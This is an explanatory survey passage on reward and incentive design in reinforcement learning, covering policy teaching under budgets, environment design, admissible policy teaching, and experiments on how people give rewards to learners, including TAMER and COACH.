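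A learner that can request demonstrations can choose tasks likely to reveal a constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method of this kind for constraints in continuous spaces. The program keeps a statistical estimate of where the constraints lie and how uncertain that estimate is at each place. It then chooses start and goal positions for the next demonstration so that the demonstrator's route will reduce the uncertainty. In the walking example, the learner could request a walk between two houses at opposite ends of the footpath. If the walker goes the long way round, that route reveals the ban, which the walks home could not.

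Demonstrations of violations would reveal the limits of what is allowed more quickly, but some violations, such as driving into a wall, are dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) therefore learns constraints without any unsafe examples, and shows a quadcopter and a swimming robot reaching their goals under learned rules for avoiding collisions. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, instead train a policy to imitate the demonstrations and follow the same constraints, and report that it handles several types of constraint at once. With either approach, one must still decide whether the demonstrator avoided something because it was forbidden or because it was unwanted. If the learner can ask questions, asking whether the garden is off limits may settle more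 than watching another hundred walks.

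## How far a teacher can steer an agent with limited rewards

A teacher wants to change what a person does, not just infer the person's rewards and bans, but often can't give orders. In *policy teaching*, the agent has its own rewards, and the teacher may add incentives to them. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a child who goes to the park after school instead of coming home. The parents can offer more television or money for a snack, but the child decides where to walk.

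### The same behaviour at ten times the price

Suppose a pupil can play, which is worth 5 to them, or study, which is worth 2. To get the pupil to study, the teacher has to offer a reward worth more than 3 for studying.

| Pupil | Play | Study | What the teacher must add to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild tastes | 5 | 2 | More than 3 |
| Strong tastes | 50 | 20 | More than 30 |
| Either pupil, with play unavailable | – | 2 or 20 | Nothing |

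Without an incentive, both pupils play, and even a perfect observer could not tell which is which, because their rewards differ only in scale. The scale matters to a teacher because an incentive of 4 changes the mild pupil's behavior but not the other's. Zhang and Parkes compare the ineffective incentive to offering a car buyer a five-dollar discount. A seller who has correctly inferred which options the buyer prefers, but not how strongly, could make that mistake.

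### The cheapest incentive for one policy

An incentive function Δ gives each state a number, and the agent then maximises R + Δ instead of R. Zhang and Parkes put two limits on it:

- Δ(s) is never negative, so the teacher can't punish.
- If the agent follows the policy that the teacher wants, the expected discounted sum of the incentives it collects is at most a budget D_max.

A policy is *teachable* if some incentive function within these limits makes the agent adopt it. One version of the problem also caps the incentive in any single state.

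If the teacher knows the agent's rewards and has one target policy T in mind, finding the cheapest incentives is easy. The teacher minimises the expected cost subject to the budget and to

(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε

in every state, for every action a that departs from the target there. This is Ng and Russell's condition with the incentives added to the reward. The small positive number ε makes the agent strictly prefer the target, so that it has no ties to break. Since the target is fixed, so are the visit counts, and each requirement is just a weighted sum of incentives that must exceed some number. Minimising a weighted sum under such requirements is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large.

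The walker prefers the winding park path, worth 0.6 a step, to the street. A parent wants the walker to use the street instead and can put an incentive either on the street or at home.

| Place of the incentive | Incentive must exceed | Expected discounted cost from the crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Home | 0.33 per step | 2.70 |

An incentive at home works because the street gets the walker there sooner. But the walker collects it at every step from then on, so it requires eleven times as much total reward as an incentive on the street. The linear program would therefore put the incentive on the street. If the parent's budget is 0.2, neither placement works, so the street policy isn't teachable. Some policies can't be taught on any budget, such as having the guard robot stay in whichever room it is in, because no reward on states makes them strictly best.

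### Choosing what to teach

Teachers often value some outcomes more than others and want the best policy they can get the agent to follow with limited rewards, rather than one particular policy. The parents would like the child to come straight home, but their rewards may only be enough to get the child to come home after visiting the park.

This makes the problem much harder. Suppose a teacher has a budget of 7 for three pieces of homework.

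| Homework | Value to the teacher | Incentive the pupil needs |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 7 | 5 |
| Reading | 5 | 4 |
| Exercises | 4 | 3 |

The essay gives the most value for each unit of incentive, but rewarding it leaves too little incentive for either of the other tasks, so the teacher gets a total value of 7. Rewarding the reading and the exercises instead gives 9. With three tasks the teacher can check every combination, but thirty tasks have more than a billion combinations.

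The *knapsack problem* is to choose items of different weights and values so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. Zhang and Parkes show that any knapsack problem can be turned into a teaching problem. The agent goes through the items one by one and may take or leave each. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the teacher the item's value, and the teacher's budget for incentives equals the weight limit. A fast general method for finding the best teachable policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem fast too. Because the knapsack problem is *NP-hard*, the teaching problem is as well, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. The teaching problem stays NP-hard if the teacher subtracts the cost of the incentives from the value of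 the result.

Zhang and Parkes solved moderately sized problems with a mixed integer program, which is like a linear program but has yes-or-no variables, here one for each action in each state. On an ordinary computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes. With five actions, 20 states allow about 95 trillion policies, so the program is far faster than checking them all, but its running time still appeared to grow exponentially.

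NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, and a teacher may not face the worst case or need an exact answer. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies nearly the same model, with a principal as the teacher. Its budget limits the total of all bonuses offered, whether or not the agent collects them. In one example, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. The principal's favourite is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal, so getting the agent to take it would require a bonus of 2. A budget of 1 is too small for that, but it is enough to move the agent to a compromise route worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal.

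They prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when the task branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached directly from only one other. But for such tasks, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that does at least as well as the best possible use of a budget B, if it may go slightly over B. They have a similar algorithm for tasks that involve no chance and last a fixed number of steps. This is probably good enough for homework, since few teachers have budgets so strict that they can't go slightly over.

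### Finding out what the agent wants

Teachers usually don't know the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes argue against asking for them, because people find it hard to report a reward for each situation, and a teacher who can't make the agent study can't make it answer a long questionnaire either. Their teacher instead makes offers and watches what the agent does.

1. The teacher observes the agent's policy without incentives and works out which reward functions would explain it.
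2. The teacher picks one of these as a guess, along with an affordable incentive that would make an agent with those rewards adopt the target policy.
3. The teacher offers the incentive and observes the agent's new policy.
4. If the agent adopts the target, the teacher stops.
5. Otherwise the guess was wrong. The teacher rules it out, together with every other reward function that doesn't explain the response, and guesses again. If no guess is left, the target isn't teachable by the required margin.

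To rule out reward functions in step 5, the teacher applies Ng and Russell's condition to the policy the agent adopted, again with the incentives added to the reward. The incentives give the teacher a scale that observation alone can't provide, because multiplying R by ten while Δ stays the same changes the condition. If a pupil turns down an extra 10 for studying, the teacher knows that play is worth at least 10 more than study to the pupil and can rule out the mild tastes.

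Suppose the teacher can add at most 41 to the reward for studying and wants the pupil to prefer studying by at least 1. The teacher can then overcome a gap of up to 40 between play and study. The teacher first guesses that the gap is 20, the middle of the range, and offers 21. The pupil with strong tastes, whose gap is 30, keeps playing. The gap is therefore between 21 and 40, so the teacher guesses 30.5 and offers 31.5, and the pupil studies.

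The agent with mild preferences would have accepted the first offer, and the teacher would have stopped there, offering 21 when just over 3 was enough. When the agent's rewards are unknown, Zhang and Parkes drop the requirement that incentives be as small as possible. The teacher finds an incentive that works without identifying the agent's true rewards.

If the teacher is looking for the best teachable policy instead of a fixed target, it has to keep searching after the agent accepts an offer, because another offer might achieve more. The teacher remembers the best result so far and considers only guesses that would let it beat that result by at least some amount κ. Zhang and Parkes prove that this process ends after a finite number of rounds, with a result no more than κ worse than the best policy the teacher could strictly induce.

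For a fixed target, they also prove a bound on the number of rounds. If each guess is at the centre of the remaining reward functions, a refusal rules out at least 1/e of them by volume, or about 37%. The teacher then needs at most

|S| log_b(R_max / δ)

rounds, where |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest reward the agent could have, b is about 1.58, and δ = ε(1 − γ)/2γ. For 100 states, a largest reward of 10, a margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 2,100 rounds. Few agents would put up with that many offers.

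In simulations, the teacher needed far fewer rounds. In one, an advertiser offered a website's publisher incentives to arrange its links in a certain way, and succeeded after about 10 rounds on average in problems with up to 100 states. In another, parents tried to get a child home from school across a small grid. Their budget was usually enough to get the child to come home by way of the park, but not to come straight home. The best guessing method took fewer than 7 rounds on average to find the best teachable policy and confirm that no better one was within the budget. It guessed rewards well inside the range that was still possible, and chose incentives that would make the agent prefer the new policy by as wide a margin as possible. A teacher who guessed the rewards that promised the best result did poorly on smaller grids.

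These averages come from 10 random cases for each grid size. The simulated parents also knew the rough scale of the rewards, because they started with an upper limit of twice the largest reward possible in the simulation. A real teacher who can't tell whether play is worth 5 or 50 might need more rounds.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, use incentives only to find out which of several known types an agent belongs to. A teacher couldn't tell the two pupils apart by offering 1, because both would still play, or by offering 40, because both would study. An offer of 10 separates them, because only the pupil with mild tastes accepts. The method looks for incentives that make the types behave as differently as possible, and weighs the information gained against the cost of the incentives. In simulated grid worlds, it identified types more accurately and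 quickly than observation without incentives. The types can also differ in what their actions do, so a teacher might learn from an incentive that someone can't do a task, not just that they don't want to.

### A pupil who holds out for more

The guarantees hold only if the agent plans perfectly, its own rewards don't change, and incentives simply add to those rewards. If paying a pupil makes studying less enjoyable, for instance, the teacher's earlier observations are no longer reliable. Fixed rewards also mean that the pupil doesn't come to enjoy studying, and so goes back to playing when the incentive stops.

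The assumption that the agent plans perfectly matters most when the incentive is only just large enough. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that a tiny change in the bonuses can switch the agent from one policy to another, with very different results. If the pupil with mild tastes is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, adding 3.1 to the reward for studying makes the pupil study only 52% of the time, and the teacher would have to add about 5.9 to reach 95%. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) therefore designs incentives for agents that sometimes choose a worse option by chance. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) considers an agent that is still learning its own rewards, which the teacher never sees.

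The most questionable assumption is that the agent is *myopically rational*, meaning it responds to the current offer without considering how its response affects later offers. The pupil with mild tastes has a good reason to think ahead. If the pupil refuses 21, the teacher next offers 31.5, and further refusals bring offers of about 36.8, 39.4 and 40.7. After one more refusal, the teacher concludes that the pupil can't be taught and gives up. By refusing 21, the pupil loses 18 on the first day, since studying would have given 23 and play gives 5, but earns an extra 10.5 on every later day. This is worthwhile for any pupil who values a reward tomorrow at more than about 63% of the same reward today.

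In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes discuss when a teacher can still succeed with such an agent. If the teacher cares only about whether the agent adopts the target behaviour, and the agent prefers every offer to having none, the agent won't want the teacher to give up. A sufficiently patient agent then ends up doing what the teacher wants, but the teacher may have to give much more reward. The patient pupil, for example, eventually studies for a reward of about 40 instead of 3.

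The teacher encourages this by raising its offers after each refusal. *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025) finds the same effect in a model with two periods, a fixed budget and no penalties. The more an agent can get by complying in the second period after refusing in the first, the less reason it has to comply at once. A teacher could avoid this by committing to a single offer, but then it could not learn from refusals. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) addresses this conflict with a teacher that announces in advance how it will use past behaviour to estimate the agent's private tastes. The model allows for an agent that changes its current behaviour to influence future incentives.

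Knowing the policy exactly is another strong assumption, since a teacher may see only part of what an agent does. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to partial observations and to teachers who care about what the agent does in only some states.

### Taking play away

The incentive a pupil needs depends on the best alternative to studying. Suppose studying is worth 2 to the pupil. If play is worth 5, the teacher has to add more than 3. If the playground is closed but the pupil can draw, which is worth 4, the teacher has to add more than 2. If neither is available, studying needs no incentive. A teacher with limited rewards may therefore achieve more by changing the pupil's options than by adding incentives.

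Zhang and Parkes call the general problem *environment design*, in which the teacher may change the available actions or their effects as well as the rewards. They explain that the method of guessing and observing carries over with few changes. After each change, the teacher applies the same condition to the agent's rewards, but with the new environment's actions and transition probabilities. The process still ends after a finite number of rounds, as long as the states stay the same and the changes have the effects the teacher intended. They warn that finding environments that lead to a given policy may take much more computation than finding incentives that do, and they leave the question of what such changes can and cannot achieve to later work.

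Zhang and colleagues' general framework covers changes such as rearranging a website or putting obstacles in a robot's way. If the teacher has a finite list of possible agents, the number of rounds is at most the length of the list plus the number of steps in a search for the best achievable result. For 50 possible agents and a result measured to within 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, the maximum is 57 rounds. But their detailed application changes only the agent's costs, so it doesn't show how well a teacher could do by removing actions.

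Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, change what actions do and leave the agent's rewards alone. They compare this to fitting stabilisers to a child's bicycle. A sweet may make the child try harder, but it doesn't make balancing easier. In their test, a simulated learner had to cross hilly ground on a grid of 16 squares. Steps uphill often failed, and steps downhill could carry the learner too far. The teacher wanted it to go round the edge instead of taking the shortest route through the middle. The teacher changed the chances of moving between squares, in effect digging a hole in the middle that was hard to climb out of. The learner settled on the edge route after four rounds of planning, as many as it had needed to find the shortest route without a teacher.

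Rabinovich and colleagues found that diverting the learner to the edge route took more effort than helping it learn the shortest route faster. Their measure, which combines changes to the environment with departures from the wanted behaviour, was 7.17 for the edge route and 2.15 for the shortest route. The teacher also knew exactly how the learner updated its policy, which a parent or coach does not. On a grid of four squares, the teacher got the learner to walk in a circle, which no reward on states could have achieved. Rewards on actions could have done it too, so changing the environment has this advantage over the incentives Zhang and Parkes allowed, but not over incentives in general.

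Removing options has two drawbacks that incentives don't have. First, it can leave the agent worse off. An agent offered extra rewards and no punishments can always go on as before, so it ends up at least as well off by its own standards. But a pupil who loses the playground and has to study gets 2 instead of 5. A teacher who may close the playground can therefore get around the rule against punishments, which restricts only rewards. Second, a pupil who studies because nothing else is available reveals nothing about their preferences, so when the playground reopens, the teacher still won't know whether to offer a reward of 4 or 31 for studying.

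### Keeping the agent from inadmissible actions

Sometimes a teacher only needs the agent to avoid certain actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who can't remove these *inadmissible* actions and so has to make them unattractive. The designer knows the original reward function and replaces it with a new one. Unlike Zhang and Parkes's teacher, the designer may lower rewards as well as raise them.

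There is no fixed budget. The cost is the distance between the two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The designer wants a low cost and an agent that still does well by the original rewards, so the quantity to minimise is

cost − λ × performance

where λ says how much performance matters. The agent may choose any deterministic policy that comes within a margin ε of the best under the new rewards, so every such policy has to be admissible.

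With a single state and two actions, one can work out the answer by hand. Suppose the inadmissible action is worth 3, the admissible one is worth 1, and the required margin is 0.2. Let the new reward of the inadmissible action be x. The new reward of the admissible action must then be x + 0.2. The cheapest solution changes both by the same amount:

3 − x = (x + 0.2) − 1

This gives x = 1.9, so the new rewards are 1.9 for the inadmissible action and 2.1 for the admissible one. Each changes by 1.1, at a cost of √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.56. A designer who could only raise rewards would have to raise the admissible action's reward to 3.2, at a cost of 2.2. Lowering only the inadmissible action's reward, to 0.8, has the same cost. Splitting the change between the two rewards has a lower cost because the formula squares each change before adding them.

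Banihashem and colleagues prove a general formula for tasks in which actions don't affect what happens next. In each state, the designer picks the admissible action with the highest original reward, raises it, and cuts every other action that exceeds a threshold x down to x. The threshold solves

Σ max(R(a) − x, 0) = x − R(a*) + ε/μ

where a* is the chosen action, the sum runs over all the others, and μ is the share of time the agent spends in the state, with later time discounted. In the example, μ is 1.

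If there are two inadmissible actions worth 3, the threshold rises to 2.27 and the admissible action's reward to 2.47. Lowering the inadmissible rewards now means changing two rewards instead of one, so each cut is smaller and the raise to the admissible reward is larger. The margin also has to be larger in states that the agent seldom visits. If the agent spends only a tenth of its time in the state with two actions, the margin there has to be 2 instead of 0.2, and the new rewards are 1 for the inadmissible action and 3 for the admissible one. Taking the inadmissible action in a rare state hardly affects the agent's total reward, so a small difference in rewards wouldn't deter an agent that tolerates small losses.

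When actions do affect what happens next, the problem becomes very hard. The hardness theorem holds even if the designer cares only about cost. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell apart problems whose cheapest solution costs at most some amount ξ and problems whose cheapest solution costs more than

ξ × √((|S| × |A|)^(1 − p))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can therefore guarantee a cost within this factor of the lowest possible. If p is 0.1, the factor for 100 states and 4 actions is about 15. This rules out a guarantee for all problems, but a method may still do well on most.

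The result is surprising because forcing the agent into one particular policy is an easier problem. Researchers had studied that problem as an attack, in which someone controls an agent by tampering with its rewards, and Banihashem and colleagues can solve it approximately, with a guarantee. Letting the agent adopt any admissible policy can only improve the best solution, but there may be exponentially many such policies, and the designer, like the teacher with a budget for homework, doesn't know which one is easiest to teach.

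They therefore propose a local search. It starts from the admissible policy that performs best under the original rewards and estimates the cost of teaching it. It then goes through the states that the policy visits, starting with those where the teaching cost seems highest. In each state, it rules out the current action, finds the best remaining admissible policy, and switches to that policy if it balances cost and performance better. The search ends when no single change of this kind helps.

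They tested the search on three small navigation tasks, with λ = 1 and a margin of 0.1. The table shows cost minus performance, so lower is better. The method in the middle column picks the admissible policy that minimizes the largest sacrifice in any one state.

| Task | Teach the best-performing admissible policy | Minimise the largest sacrifice | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the edge of a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
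| Avoid an action that an attacker could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff task, the search kept its starting policy, a longer path that avoids the edge. Minimising the largest sacrifice produced an agent that moved back and forth between the start and the square below it. This policy is admissible but useless, which shows why the search must also consider performance. In the task with the hijacked action, the most valuable goal was worth 50 but off limits. The search sent the agent to a goal worth 5 rather than one worth 10 because this required smaller changes to the rewards. On the grass map, it also sent the agent to a less rewarding goal that required smaller changes.

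The search can't do worse than its starting policy, so the comparison with the first method shows only how much the search gains. That gain was large in one task, modest in another and zero in the cliff task. The figures don't measure how far the search's result is from the best possible solution. The method also needs a table of all the states and actions, so it can't be used for most realistic robots. Banihashem and colleagues name this as the main thing to improve.

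Two more recent papers study related problems. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a teacher rewrites rewards to help an agent learn, but the agent must end up with a policy that was already optimal under the original rewards. That requirement would defeat the purpose on the grass map, where the original optimal policy crosses the grass. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one leader pays several agents whose combined behaviour affects the leader's results. The payments can't be negative, so the leader has to pay an agent at least 2 to choose an action worth 1 to it over an action worth 3, however harmful the second action is.

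## What people mean when they reward a learner

A teacher who offers a pupil extra television for studying expects the pupil to weigh it against an afternoon of play. A parent who says "good" to a toddler may only mean that the toddler has just done the right thing. A reward can therefore be a quantity for the learner to maximise or a comment on the learner's last action. Both readings lead to the same behaviour if the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, but they can lead to different behaviour when a task takes several steps.

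### Praise on the way to a door

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to go through a door three steps away. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step back, and the lesson ends when the learner reaches the door.

A learner that takes each reward as a comment concludes that stepping forward is right, and walks to the door. A learner that maximises the discounted sum, with a discount factor of 0.9, compares these totals:

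- walking to the door: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71
- stepping forward and back for ever: 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 5.26

The second learner never arrives. Researchers call this kind of loop a *positive reward cycle* because the learner returns to where it started with a net gain.

The teacher can break the cycle by rewarding only the step through the door, so that every detour delays the reward. Punishing steps back also works if each penalty is greater than 0.71. Potential shaping avoids such cycles because the agent loses each bonus when it leaves the state. But a teacher who only reacts to each step as it happens will do none of these.

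A time limit doesn't solve the problem. A learner with seven steps can collect 5 rewards instead of 3 by going forward and back twice before walking to the door. A short-sighted learner, with a discount factor below about 0.62, does go straight in, because one reward now is worth more to it than two rewards after a step back.

### Training virtual dogs

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) used a similar task to find out which reading people have in mind. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles and should reach a house in the top right. It should walk up the left side and along the top, without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each move, the participant responds on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

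In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. The researchers added up the reward a dog would collect on a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, so a dog that maximised reward would keep walking in circles. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

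In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these data and added experiments. A belief that dogs don't add up rewards probably doesn't explain the positive cycles, because 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. The loop gives this sequence if the teacher praises every right step and scolds every wrong one. The wording of the scale didn't matter much either. Among 80 new participants, 36 of the 40 who could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits created a positive cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could give only scolding and praise.

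Other participants trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. Late in the training, after two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and 37 participants gave the loop a total of +0.67 on average. A second group of 41 saw the loop after seven perfect days and gave it +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. The drop weakens the case, because animal trainers who use rewards as incentives also phase them out. Ho and colleagues reply that a teacher who wanted to remove the cycle could easily have made the total negative, and that other cycles may have remained. Rewards for correct steps along the path were still about 0.4 after seven perfect days.

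In the most informative experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. There were three groups of 180 people, and each person trained one of six programs for ten "days" of up to ten steps. Four programs maximised reward, and the other two used Bayes' theorem to work out which behaviour the teacher wanted. For one group, a muddy four-year-old on his way to the bathroom replaced the dog.

Suppose a program of this kind is doing the door task and starts with a 50% probability that forward is the right step and a 50% probability that back is. Its model of teachers is that they praise right steps 80% of the time and wrong steps 20% of the time. One "good" after a step forward raises the probability that forward is right to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. More praise makes the program more certain but gives it no reason to go back and earn the praise again.

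People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that inferred the target. The reward maximisers tended to collect rewards on the path without going into the house, and people did not reduce those rewards in response. The better a program was at maximising reward, the less often people succeeded in teaching it the task. Teaching all six was possible, since simulated teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished detours eventually did so.

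Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate. Another explanation is that people grade one step at a time and never work out the total. A participant can know that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises without noticing that their own feedback offers this trade. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, most participants graded situations one at a time although they had been trained in reinforcement learning. Under either explanation, the total of a person's rewards is a poor guide to what the person wants.

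Reading rewards as comments on the learner's last action isn't always right either. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, but 16 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even one leading away from the house. A learner that read those rewards as comments would conclude that walking away from the house was correct. These 16 teachers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to know the difference between path and garden.

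There is also some evidence about how recipients interpret feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one. Whether children and dogs take praise as a message is still an open question.

### Praise for what comes next

People also use rewards to guide what a learner does next. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) examined whether the rewards people give are compatible with those reinforcement learning is designed for. Participants taught a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot added their rewards to those from its environment and maximised the discounted total. Their earlier paper on this work, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, reports that people used the reward signal both to judge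 past actions and to guide the next one.

Suppose the robot has just put down a spoon and now faces a bowl. The teacher gives a reward that means "yes, use the bowl". The program attributes the reward to the last action, so it learns that putting down spoons is good. A learner that interprets rewards as comments makes the same mistake, because it also applies them to past actions.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could guide it. In a second user study, the robot learned significantly better on several measures. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra information in the guidance and some from clearer rewards.

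*Sophie's Kitchen*, a project summary from the MIT Media Lab, reports that people also gave more positive than negative feedback overall. This is a problem for a reward-maximising learner when success ends the task. If a teacher's feedback averages +0.3 per step, wandering for ever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, which is more than the 2.71 for walking to the door. The summary also reports that people change how they reward as they learn how the robot works, and it recommends that a robot show what it is about to do, for example by looking at the object it will use next.

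### Predicting the teacher's judgement

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a learning method for teachers who comment on individual actions. TAMER repeats three steps.

1. The teacher watches the learner and presses one key for good behaviour or another for bad.
2. The program compares this signal with the one it predicted for that state and action, and adjusts its predictions.
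3. In the next state, the program takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

TAMER doesn't add up future signals. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as setting the discount factor to 0. The justification is that the teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. In the door example, the program predicts 1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so it walks to the door.

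The teacher's reaction time makes it hard to tell which action a signal refers to. In one test, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The program therefore assumed that each signal referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If the teacher presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

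Nine people trained the program to play Tetris after two practice runs each. By the third game, their programs cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Other methods had learned little or nothing by then. The best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could climb out. For the first five attempts, their cars did better on average than both standard programs used for comparison. After that, one of those programs did about as well. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program a computer.

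TAMER gives up planning to gain this speed. Suppose the teacher praises only the step through the door. A reward maximiser works backwards and finds that the last step is worth 1, the one before it 0.9 and the first 0.81, so it heads for the door from anywhere. TAMER learns that the last step is good, but two steps away it has no reason to prefer stepping forward to stepping back. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that ignoring future rewards prevents positive cycles but also useful generalisation to later actions.

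TAMER therefore needs a teacher who can judge every step. A chess beginner could no longer just reward checkmate, because the program would learn only the beginner's opinion of each move. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program to play any better. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the teacher's signals already define a policy. These signals, like the guard robot's reward for the right action in each room, give no guidance in a new situation unless it resembles one the teacher has commented on.

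TAMER also ignores silence, since a silent teacher may have looked away or stopped teaching. But some teachers convey information by giving no feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed algorithms that account for this by interpreting feedback according to each teacher's strategy. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a teacher is silent after 70% of wrong actions and 30% of right ones. Silence then raises the probability that the action was wrong from 50% to 70%.

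### Better or worse than usual

Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as a learner improves, but did not test this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), they showed people good, average and bad behaviour and recorded the feedback. Whether people approved of a decision depended partly on how the learner was behaving at the time.

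Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the action's value and V(s) is the state's value, both under the current policy. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does. Suppose trampling the flowers is worth 0 to a dog's owner, stopping at the edge is worth 0.5, and keeping to the path is worth 1. One dog tramples the flowers 80% of the time and does each of the other two 10% of the time. Another dog keeps to the path 80% of the time.

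| What the dog does | Advantage for the dog that usually tramples | Advantage for the dog that usually keeps to the path |
|---|---|---|
| Tramples the flowers | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| Stops at the edge | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Keeps to the path | +0.85 | +0.15 |

In this model, the owner praises the first dog for stopping at the edge but scolds the second for the same thing. As the dog improves, the owner praises it less for keeping to the path.

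In many reinforcement learning programs, one part chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected they turned out. In COACH, the teacher replaces the critic. A basic version of the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, f is the feedback, and α is the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. If two actions are equally likely and α is 0.5, feedback of +1 raises the chance of the action from 50% to 62%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, because it means the action was about as good as usual. The teacher can therefore stop praising a trained learner without it forgetting what it has learned.

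The experiments with virtual dogs partly support this model. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, which people need to know to judge an action against the dog's usual behaviour. Their rewards also fell as the dog improved. But participants still gave about 0.4 after a week of perfect performance, when a correct step has an advantage of 0 because the dog always takes it. People's feedback therefore seems to depend partly on improvement and partly on whether the action was right.

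MacGlashan and colleagues report that when feedback depends on the current policy, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The 2019 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extends the method to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback is about the right policy, the reward or the advantage. They prove that a modified version converges with each of the three, which is useful because a learner usually can't tell in advance which kind a teacher will give.

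COACH can adapt to a teacher whose standards rise, but, like TAMER, it leaves the long-term reasoning to the teacher. The table shows how each learner would behave in the door example.

| Learner | What "good" means to it | Praise for every step towards the door | Praise only at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | An amount to collect | Steps forward and back for ever | Works out the whole route |
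| TAMER | A judgement to predict | Walks to the door | Learns mainly the last step |
| COACH | Better than usual | Walks to the door | Learns mainly the last step |

### Trained teachers and pairs of clips

These problems may come from untrained teachers and crude signals. A teacher who knows that the learner adds up rewards can avoid cycles, as the simulated teachers did, and on a grid of nine tiles this may well be enough. The participants watched their learners fail for ten days, but nobody had told them that praise accumulates, and a short explanation could have helped.

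Training in reinforcement learning is a less reliable safeguard against badly designed rewards in larger tasks. Ho and colleagues note that positive cycles, which let a learner keep collecting reward by repeating the same actions, are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. In Booth and colleagues' study, an agent whose designer had relevant training stood at the water and drank for ever because each drink earned more reward. Rewarding only the final result avoids this mistake but gives the learner little guidance in a long task.

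People can compare clips instead of giving points, as they did to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This is less safe than it seems, because the program still has to turn their answers into points. Suppose a person prefers a three-step clip in which the learner walks to the door to one in which it steps forward, back and forward again. A reward of 1 for each step forward fits this preference, since it gives the clips totals of 3 and 2. But a learner that maximises this reward never reaches the door, because it can keep earning points by stepping back and forth.

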